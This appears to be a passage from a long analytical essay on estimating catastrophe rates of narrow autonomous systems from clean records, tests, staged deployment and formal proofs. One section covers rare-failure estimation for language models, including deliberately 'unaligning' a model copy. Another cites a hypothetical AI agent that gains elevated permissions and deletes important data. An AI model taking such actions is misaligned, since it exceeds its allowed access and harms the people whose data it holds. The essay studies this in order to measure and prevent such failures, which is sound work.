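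Suppose the alternative to zero is an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.001. Averaging exp(−λT) over that distribution gives 1000/(1000 + T), so

Bayes factor = 1 + 0.001T.

After 500 system-years the factor is 1.5, which raises a 50% probability that the claim is true to 60%. A factor of 10 now takes 9,000 system-years, because the distribution includes rates far below 0.001, and at those rates a clean record is almost as likely as it would be at a rate of zero. The log-uniform prior from 0.000001 to 0.1 gives such low rates even more weight, so a factor of 10 against that alternative takes about 218,000 system-years.

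Here are the Bayes factors in favour of zero for the inventory's totals and the illustrative record:

| Clean record | Against a rate of exactly 0.001 | Against the exponential distribution | Against the log-uniform distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict, 6 design-years | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.05 |
| Middle, 220 design-years | 1.25 | 1.22 | 1.47 |
| Illustrative, 500 system-years | 1.65 | 1.5 | 1.64 |
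| Broad, 5,300 design-years | 200 | 6.3 | 2.5 |

The factor of 200 in the last row is strong evidence against a rate of 0.001, but the other two columns show that it isn't strong evidence for a rate of zero. The factor depends on the guess that there are 200 independent trading systems.

### Zero and nearly zero

However long a record without catastrophes is, some positive rate fits it almost as well as zero does. If the catastrophe rate λ is 1/(100T), where T is the length of the record in system-years, the Bayes factor in favor of zero is exp(0.01), or about 1.01. That rate is one catastrophe per 50,000 system-years if the record is 500 system-years long, and one per 100 million if it is a million system-years long.

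This seems to conflict with the factor 1 + 0.001T, which grows without limit. The factor becomes large because the exponential prior puts only 0.1% of its probability on rates below one in a million, so once a long record has ruled out the higher rates, little probability remains on any rate other than zero.

*Conservative Claims about the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2015) shows how an assessor's prior beliefs can limit what testing establishes. In one example, an assessor is 90% confident that a program will never fail, assigns a 5% probability to a failure rate above one in 1,000 demands, and assigns the remaining 5% to rates between zero and one in 1,000. In the worst case, that remaining 5% all falls on rates too close to zero for testing to distinguish from it. The assessor's confidence that the program will never fail then rises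 to 94.7% after 10,000 successful demands, and further successes barely increase it because its limit is 0.90/0.95.

With a smooth curve that doesn't concentrate probability near zero, the same 10,000 successes raise confidence to 99.3%. Zhao and colleagues find the smooth curve more reasonable, because few people would assign a block of probability to a single non-zero failure rate. They may be right, but the difference between 94.7% and 99.3% comes entirely from the shape of the curve the assessor chose before the first test.

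### An acceptably low rate

The defender can correctly reply that a safe harbor doesn't require zero risk. Aguirre's scheme requires the risk to be below an authorised level, and no regulator of cars or aircraft insists that accidents be impossible.

A lower standard must still be stated as a number. Suppose that a legislature would tolerate one catastrophe per century from the 17 designs in the middle total, or about 0.0006 per design-year. By the rule of three, supporting that rate takes 5,100 design-years without a catastrophe. The middle record has only 220, so its upper bound is 23 times the tolerable rate. If an exemption encouraged developers to put 100 designs into service, the tolerable rate per design would fall to 0.0001 and the required record would grow to 30,000 design-years. Including trading algorithms doesn't solve the problem, because the 225 designs in the broad total would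 together still be limited to one catastrophe per century.

The defender might object that an upper bound is not a best estimate. With the log-uniform prior, the middle record raised the probability of a rate below 0.001 from 60% to 85%. But a rate of 0.001 for each of 17 designs would still mean a catastrophe about every 59 years, and there is a 15% chance that the true rate is higher.

### A system without the means to do great harm

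A better reply is that confidence in narrow systems rests on the limits of what they can do rather than on their record. A chess engine only outputs moves, so nobody needs centuries of safe operation to believe that it won't kill 100 people. The defender can say the same of any system that lacks the means to do great harm.

The claim seems right by any practical standard for chess engines and AlphaFold. But the inventory gives those systems no exposure because they could not have caused a catastrophe. It counts exposure only for systems where someone can describe how they might kill 100 people or lose $10 billion, for example if two metro trains collide or a faulty update reaches a fleet of robotaxis. For these systems, anyone defending the claim has to argue that safeguards block every such route, which is much harder.

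Suppose a defender is 95% confident that narrow systems cannot cause catastrophes, and otherwise expects 0.001 catastrophes per design-year. The 220 design-years of the middle record raise that confidence to 96%. A sceptic who starts at 10% ends at 12%. These changes are small, so nearly all of their disagreement is about engineering. Strong prior confidence can cut the necessary testing to a feasible amount, as *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) notes for autonomous vehicles, but the developer must then justify that confidence to the regulator instead of driving the remaining test miles.

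Part of that justification is a serious search for routes to harm. Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* describes doctors who said early in the coronavirus pandemic that there was no evidence of spread between humans, when nobody had studied the question. Likewise, "no known route to catastrophe" offers little reassurance without a serious search, such as months of work by experts.

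### The probability of perfection

Engineers who assess software for nuclear plants and aircraft can express as a probability their confidence that a system will never have a critical failure, however long it operates. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, call such a system perfect and call the assessor's confidence the probability of perfection.

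A claim that a system is probably perfect, meaning that it will never fail, is useful for systems with long lives. For an assessor to be 99% sure that a system will handle 100 demands without failing, its failure probability must be about one in 10,000 per demand. For 10,000 demands, it must be about one in a million. An assessor who is 99% sure that the system is perfect can be at least that sure that it will handle any number of demands.

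Littlewood worked on this problem for the Sizewell B nuclear power station, which has two systems that can each shut down the reactor. The main one had about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody thought it plausible to claim it was free of faults. The backup was hard-wired and did much less. As with two versions of one program, engineers can't simply multiply the two systems' failure probabilities. Littlewood and Rushby prove that they can instead multiply the probability that the main system fails on a demand by the probability that the backup is imperfect. This works because whether the backup's design contains a fault doesn't depend on which demand arrives.

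In their worked example, the main system fails on one demand in 1,000 and the backup has a 1% chance of being imperfect, which multiply to one in 100,000. They allow another one in 100,000 for causes that affect both systems, bringing the bound to about two in 100,000. They consider a chance of imperfection between 1% and 0.01% credible for thoroughly analysed systems, but acknowledge that nobody has experience assessing such numbers. A single failure of the backup destroys the claim, and the builders must then replace the whole backup.

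The approach suits systems so simple that people can examine nearly everything they do. Besides the reactor backup, Littlewood and Rushby mention the hardware "safety core" in some pacemakers and monitors that check complex equipment on aircraft. In an automated insulin system, a fixed limit on the dose might qualify, but the program that chooses the dose probably would not. Driving software does not qualify, as *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* noted.

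So narrowness does not make perfection plausible. Driving is one task, but its software is among the most complicated ever written. Even simplicity isn't enough if the specification is wrong, which is why Littlewood and Rushby judge perfection by critical safety properties rather than detailed written requirements. A function that correctly implements a rule to push an aircraft's nose down whenever one sensor reads high is not perfect in their sense.

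If some confidence that a system has no faults is already justified, a clean record adds to it. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, consider a safety system in a fleet of cars that has run for a year without a failure. If the assessor was 50% confident beforehand that the system had no faults, the chance of another clean year for a fleet of the same size is above 80%, even under the least favourable prior. With 90% confidence, it is above 95%. For longer forecasts, these lower bounds fall. The 80% bound drops to about 60% for the next ten years and eventually returns to the original 50%.

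The same reasoning gives a worst case for the average catastrophe rate. Let θ be the confidence that the rate is zero. If it isn't zero, the most damaging possibility is a rate near 1/T, because a much higher one would probably have shown itself and a much lower one would do little harm. More exactly, the worst average is the largest value over λ of

(1 − θ)λ exp(−λT) / (θ + (1 − θ) exp(−λT)).

For the middle total, assuming that all 17 designs share one rate, a θ of 50% gives at worst an average of one catastrophe every 46 years, and a θ of 95% gives one every 680 years. The 680-year figure is the most favorable to the defender in any of these calculations, and much better than the one every four years that the upper bound allows, but it is justified only if the 95% is.

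### When the safety argument is wrong

That 95% has to come from an argument, and the argument may contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2010), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated probability of disaster applies only if the calculation is sound. If X is the disaster, A means that the argument is sound and ¬A that it is not, then

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | ¬A) P(¬A).

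In one example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is one chance in 1,000 that the report is flawed and, if it is, one chance in 1,000 of the catastrophe. The reader's total is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. If the report instead claimed to prove that the catastrophe is impossible, the total would fall only to one in a million, because the reader would still allow for a flaw in the proof.

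Serious mistakes in scientific work are not rare. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out the contribution of lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy. An argument that some component lacks the means to do harm could be wrong in the same way.

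Their main test case is the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator at CERN in Geneva, but they also examine the safety report for an older collider at Brookhaven in the United States. A key analysis used about 30 steps to argue that the risk of destroying the Earth was below two in a billion per year. If each step had one chance in 10,000 of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, far higher than the estimated risk. The Brookhaven collider had run for five years before Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival might be a selection effect. If Thomas is right about the anthropic shadow, their correction may have been the mistake, but the example would still show careful experts publishing a faulty argument about a catastrophic risk. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist later spoke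 of a chance below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the Large Hadron Collider would create a disastrous black hole, though no human argument is reliable enough to support such a number.

Ord and colleagues accept that, in general, a flawed argument could overstate a risk as easily as understate it, but when an argument puts the risk at almost nothing, practically any other value is higher. They also concede that their own reasoning could be wrong. Even a reader who gives it only a 10% chance of being right should raise the one-in-a-billion estimate to about one in ten million.

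For narrow systems, this correction matters most for a claimed rate of zero and hardly at all for a claimed rate of 0.01. It also makes the clean record useful for limiting how high the rate could be if the argument from mechanism fails. At a rate of 0.05 per design-year, the chance of 220 clean design-years would be about one in 60,000, so the record practically excludes that rate. At 0.001, the chance is 80%, so the record does little to rule that rate out.

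Nobody has a good method for estimating P(A). *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) examined a related argument, that an AI model cannot cause serious harm through cyberattacks, using Assurance 2.0, a method that combines the doubts about each step. Without manual adjustments, confidence quickly fell to zero as the argument grew. The steps were also not independent, since the same staff and budget might serve several safeguards. Even with independent steps, an argument that has thirty of them at 99% confidence each warrants 74% confidence overall, well below the defender's 95%. Separate arguments for the same conclusion instead raise confidence in it. CERN's analysis of black holes had three, each of which would still apply if the previous ones failed.

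### Existing designs, new designs and the whole class

How much the record helps also depends on which systems the claim covers. The record is most relevant to designs already in service. The calculated bounds hold for these designs as long as updates haven't made them more dangerous, but the bounds describe only an average.

A claim about new designs of the same kind, such as another company's robotaxi, needs evidence about how reliably developers produce safe designs. In one simplified model, Zhao and colleagues imagined an assessor who is 95% confident that a development process produces perfect programs at least 90% of the time. They assumed that an imperfect program fails once in 1,000 demands. After ten programs had each passed 10,000 tests, the assessor's remaining 5% doubt fell to 2%. Running a hundred times as many tests on each program left the doubt at 2%, while testing 50 programs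 instead of ten reduced it to 0.05%. But if imperfect programs fail once in a million demands, passing 10,000 tests on each of 50 programs reduces the doubt only to 4.8%.

The inventory has about eight designs of driverless car, and they come from different companies, whereas Zhao and colleagues' most convincing case is a single company whose team builds similar products with the same methods. *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) lists "proven-in-use" among the concepts that recur in licensing critical systems, along with equivalence rules like those for medical devices and French railways. A newcomer's first robotaxi has no record of use, so its developer would have to show that it is equivalent to an existing one in the ways that matter for catastrophes.

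The claim that no narrow system can cause a catastrophe goes furthest beyond the record, because it depends on which past systems count as comparable. An Astral Codex Ten post shows how easily people can choose a convenient comparison for AI in general. None of about a hundred major inventions since the start of agriculture has killed humanity, which suggests a rate near zero. But the post also counts about a dozen times when a more intelligent species replaced its predecessor, and the predecessor died out each time, which suggests a rate near 100%. Someone defending the claim about narrow systems can point to chess engines, and an opponent can point to the 737 MAX, but neither is a random sample of the systems an exemption would cover.

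An expert virology system could contribute to many deaths without leaving its one task, so the argument from mechanism doesn't show that such a system cannot cause a catastrophe. The middle record doesn't show this either, because its 220 design-years all come from cars and trains. Aguirre would probably regulate such a system more strictly even if it were narrow and passive.

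## Getting stronger evidence than waiting provides

At the present number of designs, the middle record will take about 80 more years to reach 80% power against a rate of 0.001 catastrophes per design-year. Developers and regulators who can't wait that long have four main ways to learn more:

| Option | What goes in | How much exposure it can replace | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerated testing | a simulator, and the real frequency of each situation | thousands of times the length of the test, for the failures it models | the simulator leaves out a dangerous situation |
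| Shadow operation | logs of a system that makes decisions without carrying them out | about an hour for every hour logged, before anyone is at risk | the system never faces the results of its own actions |
| Staged deployment | prior confidence in the design, and clean operation so far | none, but it limits the harm while exposure builds up | a fault appears only in a large fleet |
| Formal proof | the code, a stated property and a model of the environment | all of it, for that property | harm comes from something outside the property or the model |

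### Testing danger more often than it occurs

Most hours of operation reveal little about how a system handles danger, because nothing dangerous happens in them. Accelerated testing presents dangerous situations far more often than they occur in real use, and importance sampling corrects the results for the difference. If a situation has probability p in real use and q in the test, each failure in that situation gets a weight of p/q. The estimated failure rate is the sum of these weights divided by the number of tests.

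Suppose another driver cuts in sharply ahead of an autonomous car on one trip in 10,000, and the car crashes in 1% of these cases. If it never crashes otherwise, its true rate is one crash per million trips. A tester who doesn't know this rate could estimate it as follows:

1. Simulate 10,000 trips and put a cut-in into half of them.
2. Count the crashes. About 50 of the 5,000 cut-ins will end in one.
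3. Give each crash a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002, because cut-ins are 5,000 times as common in the test as on the road.
4. Add up the weights to get 0.01 and divide by 10,000 trips. The result is one crash per million trips.

Ordinary driving would take 50 million trips to produce 50 crashes and an equally precise estimate, so the test replaces driving that is 5,000 times as long. It would replace as much driving if none of the 5,000 cut-ins ended in a crash. The rule of three would then limit the chance of a crash to 0.06% per cut-in, or 6 per 100 million trips, the same bound that 50 million trips without a crash would give.

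Both results depend on the assumed frequency of cut-ins. If cut-ins actually happen on one trip in 1,000, the true rate is ten times the estimate.

They also depend on ordinary trips being safe. Suppose the car has a second fault that causes a crash on one ordinary trip in a million. Its true crash rate is then two per million, but the 5,000 ordinary trips in the test have a 99.5% chance of missing the second fault. In the rare test that catches it, the crash has a weight of about 2 and raises the estimate to about 200 per million. Statisticians call the method unbiased because the average over many repeated tests would be correct, but almost every single test would give an estimate of half the true rate.

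### A real car in virtual traffic

Real traffic has too many vehicles and possible movements for a tester to write out every dangerous combination by hand. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained a neural network to create the danger instead. The simulated cars around the tested one mostly drive as people do in recorded traffic. At selected moments, the car that poses the greatest threat makes a hostile move, such as a sudden lane change, with a probability the network has learned. Nearly all moments in traffic are harmless and would have obscured the dangerous ones during training, so Feng and colleagues discarded them, which removed 99.8% of the time steps in their basic highway experiment.

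That experiment simulated 400-metre drives on a two-lane highway. Estimating the crash rate to within 30% took 91,000 drives in the hostile traffic and about 190 million in ordinary simulated traffic, about 2,100 times as many. The hostile traffic caused crashes in about 3 drives per 1,000, compared with 1.6 per 10 million in ordinary traffic. To check the method, Feng and colleagues ran 234 million drives in ordinary traffic, and the results matched the weighted results from the hostile traffic within the precision of the estimates.

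They then put a real car on two test tracks and had it react to virtual traffic. The evaluation took 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other, while ordinary traffic would have required more than 20 million on each. The reduction was smaller for longer simulated trips, about 940-fold for 25 kilometres, because a long trip is more likely to include some danger anyway.

Suppose autonomous cars did all American driving. Showing that they would have no more than one crash a year with at least 100 deaths would take 9 trillion miles without such a crash. A 2,100-fold reduction would bring that down to about 4.3 billion miles, which is a plausible distance for a simulator. But Feng and colleagues measured the reduction for crashes of any severity, and nobody has shown that it applies to crashes with 100 deaths.

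The simulator would also have to contain the causes of such crashes. Feng and colleagues divide driving conditions into six layers but mainly modelled two, road geometry and moving objects. They left out weather, temporary road changes and digital information, among other things. Waymo's troubles in 2025 and 2026 came from a power cut, construction zones and flooding, and a test limited to those two layers would have included none of these causes.

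Recent research mostly refines the search for dangerous situations in simulation. *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026) notes that learning programs struggle when crashes are their only feedback, and uses a "risk field" to show them how dangerous a situation is. This could make the search more efficient, but it doesn't add weather or power cuts to a simulator that lacks them.

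### Rare failures of language models

In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) applied importance sampling to language models, which choose each word or part of a word (a token) at random from calculated probabilities. They asked how often a small model trained on children's stories writes something very hard to read. Their program repeatedly rewrote the end of a story and tended to keep changes that made the text more unusual. They then used weights to correct for this preference.

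Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, instead alter a copy of the model until the failure becomes common. They sample outputs from the copy and weight each one by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy. They tested the method on more than 300 events whose true probabilities they could estimate independently. The simplest events were the appearance of particular tokens. For those with probabilities between one in 10 million and one in a billion, the method needed on average less than 1/800 of the computing that plain sampling would have needed, even counting the computing used to alter the copy. Yang and colleagues also cite earlier work by Angell and others that needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples for harmful outputs with probabilities around one in 10,000.

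The estimates are rough. When each estimate used 128 samples from the smaller of two models, 95% of repeated estimates for the rarest events were, on average, within a factor of about 16 of the truth. If the estimate is one in 100 million, the true rate could be anywhere from about one in 6 million to one in 1.6 billion. That is precise enough to rule out a failure rate of one in 1,000, which may be all someone needs to know to make a decision. The two models had about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters, far fewer than today's leading systems.

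Language models are general-purpose, so these results add nothing to the record of narrow systems. The method could work for a narrow system that also samples its actions from known probabilities. But each estimate covers only the random variation in a model's response to one fixed input. In many narrow systems, the risk comes mainly from unusual inputs, and estimating that risk requires knowing how often those inputs occur.

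### Failures missing from the test model

If a test leaves out the situations that cause some type of failure, repeating it won't reveal that failure. Say a system fails at a rate a in situations that the test includes and at a rate b in situations that it leaves out. The true rate is a + b, but the estimate approaches a as the number of tests grows. The margin of error also shrinks, so the estimate looks more certain even though it is still too low by b.

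A test that is able to produce a failure can still miss it, as with the second fault in the cut-in example. Yang and colleagues consider an AI agent that gains elevated permissions and deletes important data. A tester might steer the altered copy toward issuing a delete command. If the original model could also destroy the data by overwriting it, the copy would rarely do so, and the samples would not reveal the omission. In a toy example, they found that most batches of samples missed the neglected part of the failure region and therefore greatly understated how far the copy had departed from the original.

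Running a system in shadow mode, where it receives real inputs but nobody carries out its decisions, can reveal situations missing from its record. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, propose using logs from shadow mode to estimate the failure rate separately for each combination of conditions, such as rain, wind and time of day. They tried this on a program that detects people in traffic images, and found weak spots and gaps in the data that a single overall failure rate did not show.

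For example, suppose a detector misses one person in 10,000 in dry weather and one in 100 in rain. If 1% of the log comes from rainy weather, the overall failure rate is about 2 in 10,000, which looks fine. In a city where it rains half the time, the rate would be about 25 times as high.

Shadow operation doesn't show how other people would respond to the system's actions, such as how the driver behind would have reacted if the car had actually braked. Shadow operation also provides exposure no faster than ordinary service does, so it can't replace centuries of operation unless a very large fleet carries the shadow system.

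### Expanding only as fast as the record supports

Tests still leave doubt when a system enters service, and staged deployment limits how many people are exposed to that doubt at once. Bishop and colleagues call their version confidence bootstrapping, because each period of safe operation justifies a larger one. How much larger depends on how confident the assessor was beforehand that the system has no dangerous faults at all. Assuming the least favourable prior that fits that confidence, they calculate the prior confidence needed for each amount of future operation:

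| Future operation compared with past | For 90% confidence in no accident | For 95% | For 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 times | 26% | 50% | 86% |
| 1 times | 67% | 82% | 96% |
| 5 times | 84% | 92% | 98% |
| 100 times | 89% | 95% | 99% |

With 92% prior confidence, a clean record supports 95% confidence that five times as much future operation will also be free of catastrophes. For example, a fleet of constant size that has run for two months without a catastrophe can run for another ten at that level of confidence. In the last row, nearly all of the confidence again has to come from the prior.

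A growing fleet uses up its allowance sooner than one of constant size. If new vehicles arrive at a constant rate, total operation grows with the square of time, so reaching six units of operation takes √6, or about 2.45, times as long as reaching one. After one year, the operator has the required confidence for another 1.45 years, compared with five for a fleet of constant size.

Bishop and colleagues consider a vehicle for a restricted site such as a mine. Five vehicles run for 24 months without an accident, and this record of 120 vehicle-months supports another 600 vehicle-months of operation. If the factory then adds ten vehicles a month, the fleet will use up the 600 in about ten months. If it adds three a month for the first year and ten a month after that, the operator always has at least 15.4 months left before reaching the limit. In both cases, further safe operation keeps extending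 the limit.

For early tests on public roads, where nobody can have much confidence of that kind, they suggest a weaker starting point, such as 80% confidence that the car has at most one accident per 100 million kilometres. This supports 90% confidence that three times as much operation as in the past will be free of accidents, so one car could run for a month, then three cars, then nine. This threefold rule is an approximation that holds for only about 100 vehicle-months, after which even a car that meets the limit has a noticeable chance of an accident.

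The prior greatly affects how much further driving a clean record would support under a plan like Waymo's. If the 4,500 copy-years through June 2026 included no catastrophe of a kind that a single car could cause, and are comparable with future service, they would support another 22,500 copy-years at 92% prior confidence. A fleet of 20,000 cars would use those up in about 13 months. At 50% prior confidence, the same record would support 900 copy-years, or about 16 days of service by that fleet.

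With this method, a single accident destroys the confidence it has built, and updates weaken that confidence for the reasons given earlier. Some faults also appear only at scale. A pilot fleet of 50 cars might never have produced the backlog of requests for help that stalled Waymo's cars in San Francisco.

Staging works better for faults that show up in any small sample of copies. If CrowdStrike had sent its faulty update to 1% of the computers first and waited an hour, it would probably have disabled about 85,000 of them instead of 8.5 million.

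### What a formal proof covers

A formal proof can cover every input, which no amount of testing can do. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) announced that the company's AI model Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries, in a project with the firm Theorem. Such work used to take experts years. Claude also found bugs that had gone undetected for years. The proofs run to 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests programs by feeding them huge numbers of generated inputs.

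The proofs establish that a program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) gives their scope as 239 entry points into the libraries, inputs under 64 megabytes, and a model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. Within that scope, the rate of such failures is zero, and confirming it doesn't require years of use. The proofs don't cover other processors, larger inputs or parts of the libraries that those entry points don't reach.

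Programs can also run smoothly while doing the wrong thing. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) describes logic bugs, in which software breaks the unstated rules for how it should work. These bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools look for, and proving that a program never crashes doesn't rule them out.

A proof of this kind would have exposed CrowdStrike's error if it had covered both the program and the update. To expose the fault in AT&T's switches, it would have needed a model of when messages arrive. It would not have helped with MCAS, which pushed the aircraft's nose down without any software crash. If crashes and memory errors accounted for a fifth of a catastrophe rate of 0.001, proving them impossible would lower the rate to 0.0008.

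Testers can also combine proof with sampling. In *How Often Does Your Program Fail?*, Ray and Thakkar (2026) use a solver to prove what it can about a program, then sample only the remaining inputs. In their illustration, the solver proves in one step that a safety monitor behaves correctly on 99.4% of the inputs it will meet. Sampling only the other 0.6% makes each test about 176 times as informative. On programs whose rare failures were concentrated in a few regions, the method needed up to 100 times fewer runs than plain sampling. In the cut-in example, it would remove the need to assume that ordinary trips were safe. But the method requires a known distribution of inputs, and the current tool handles only fairly simple programs with whole-number inputs, so it is far from able to handle driving software that learned from camera images.

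The safety argument may still be mistaken. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) cites the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant as systems whose assessments before operation turned out to be badly wrong. In an example from Strigini (2025), the claimed accident risk is one in 10 million per mission, but a 10% chance that the true risk is one in 100 raises the overall risk to about one in 1,000.

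Strigini suggests two ways to improve on this. The first is a backup claim, supported by other facts, that the chance is at most one in 10,000 even when the main argument fails. This lowers the overall figure to about one in 100,000. The second is safe operation under close monitoring. After 500 missions without an accident, the worst-case average falls from one in 1,000 to about one in 13,000, even without a backup claim.

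### Records that a later estimate would need

All of these methods need data from real service, if only to set the weights or check the simulator. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, point out that hardly anyone records exposure for AI systems, so incident rates can't be calculated from a list of incidents. They call for registries that publish how many systems are deployed and how much they are used, measured for example in hours of work. They also want incident reports to state the exposure as well as what happened.

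For narrow autonomous systems, a useful register would contain at least:

- each design, its software versions, and any major components it shares with other designs
- the number of copies running each version, with their hours or miles by type of condition
- how much human help the system received, including the number of remote workers
- every event above a threshold fixed in advance, with near misses in a separate list
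- the date of each update and how many copies received it at once
- the date of each withdrawal and the reason for it

Here is what part of such a register might look like for an invented robotaxi:

| Version | Cars | Time in service | Car-years | Catastrophes | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 12 months | 1,000 | 0 | replaced |
| 2 | 1,900 | 12 months | 1,900 | 0 | withdrawn after cars stopped in a tunnel |
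| 3 | 2,400 | half a month | 100 | 0 | in service |

The company could truthfully advertise 3,000 car-years without a catastrophe, which puts an upper bound of 0.1% per car-year on the chance of one. That bound applies to version 3 only if neither update made catastrophes more likely. The 100 car-years of version 3 alone give a bound of 3%, thirty times as high. For a fault that all the cars share, the relevant record is the half month that version 3 has been in use.

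The entry for version 2 is the most likely to disappear, because nobody sells or supports that version any more. It also contains the only known way this design might have killed many people, and a tester would want to simulate that tunnel before version 3 drives through it.
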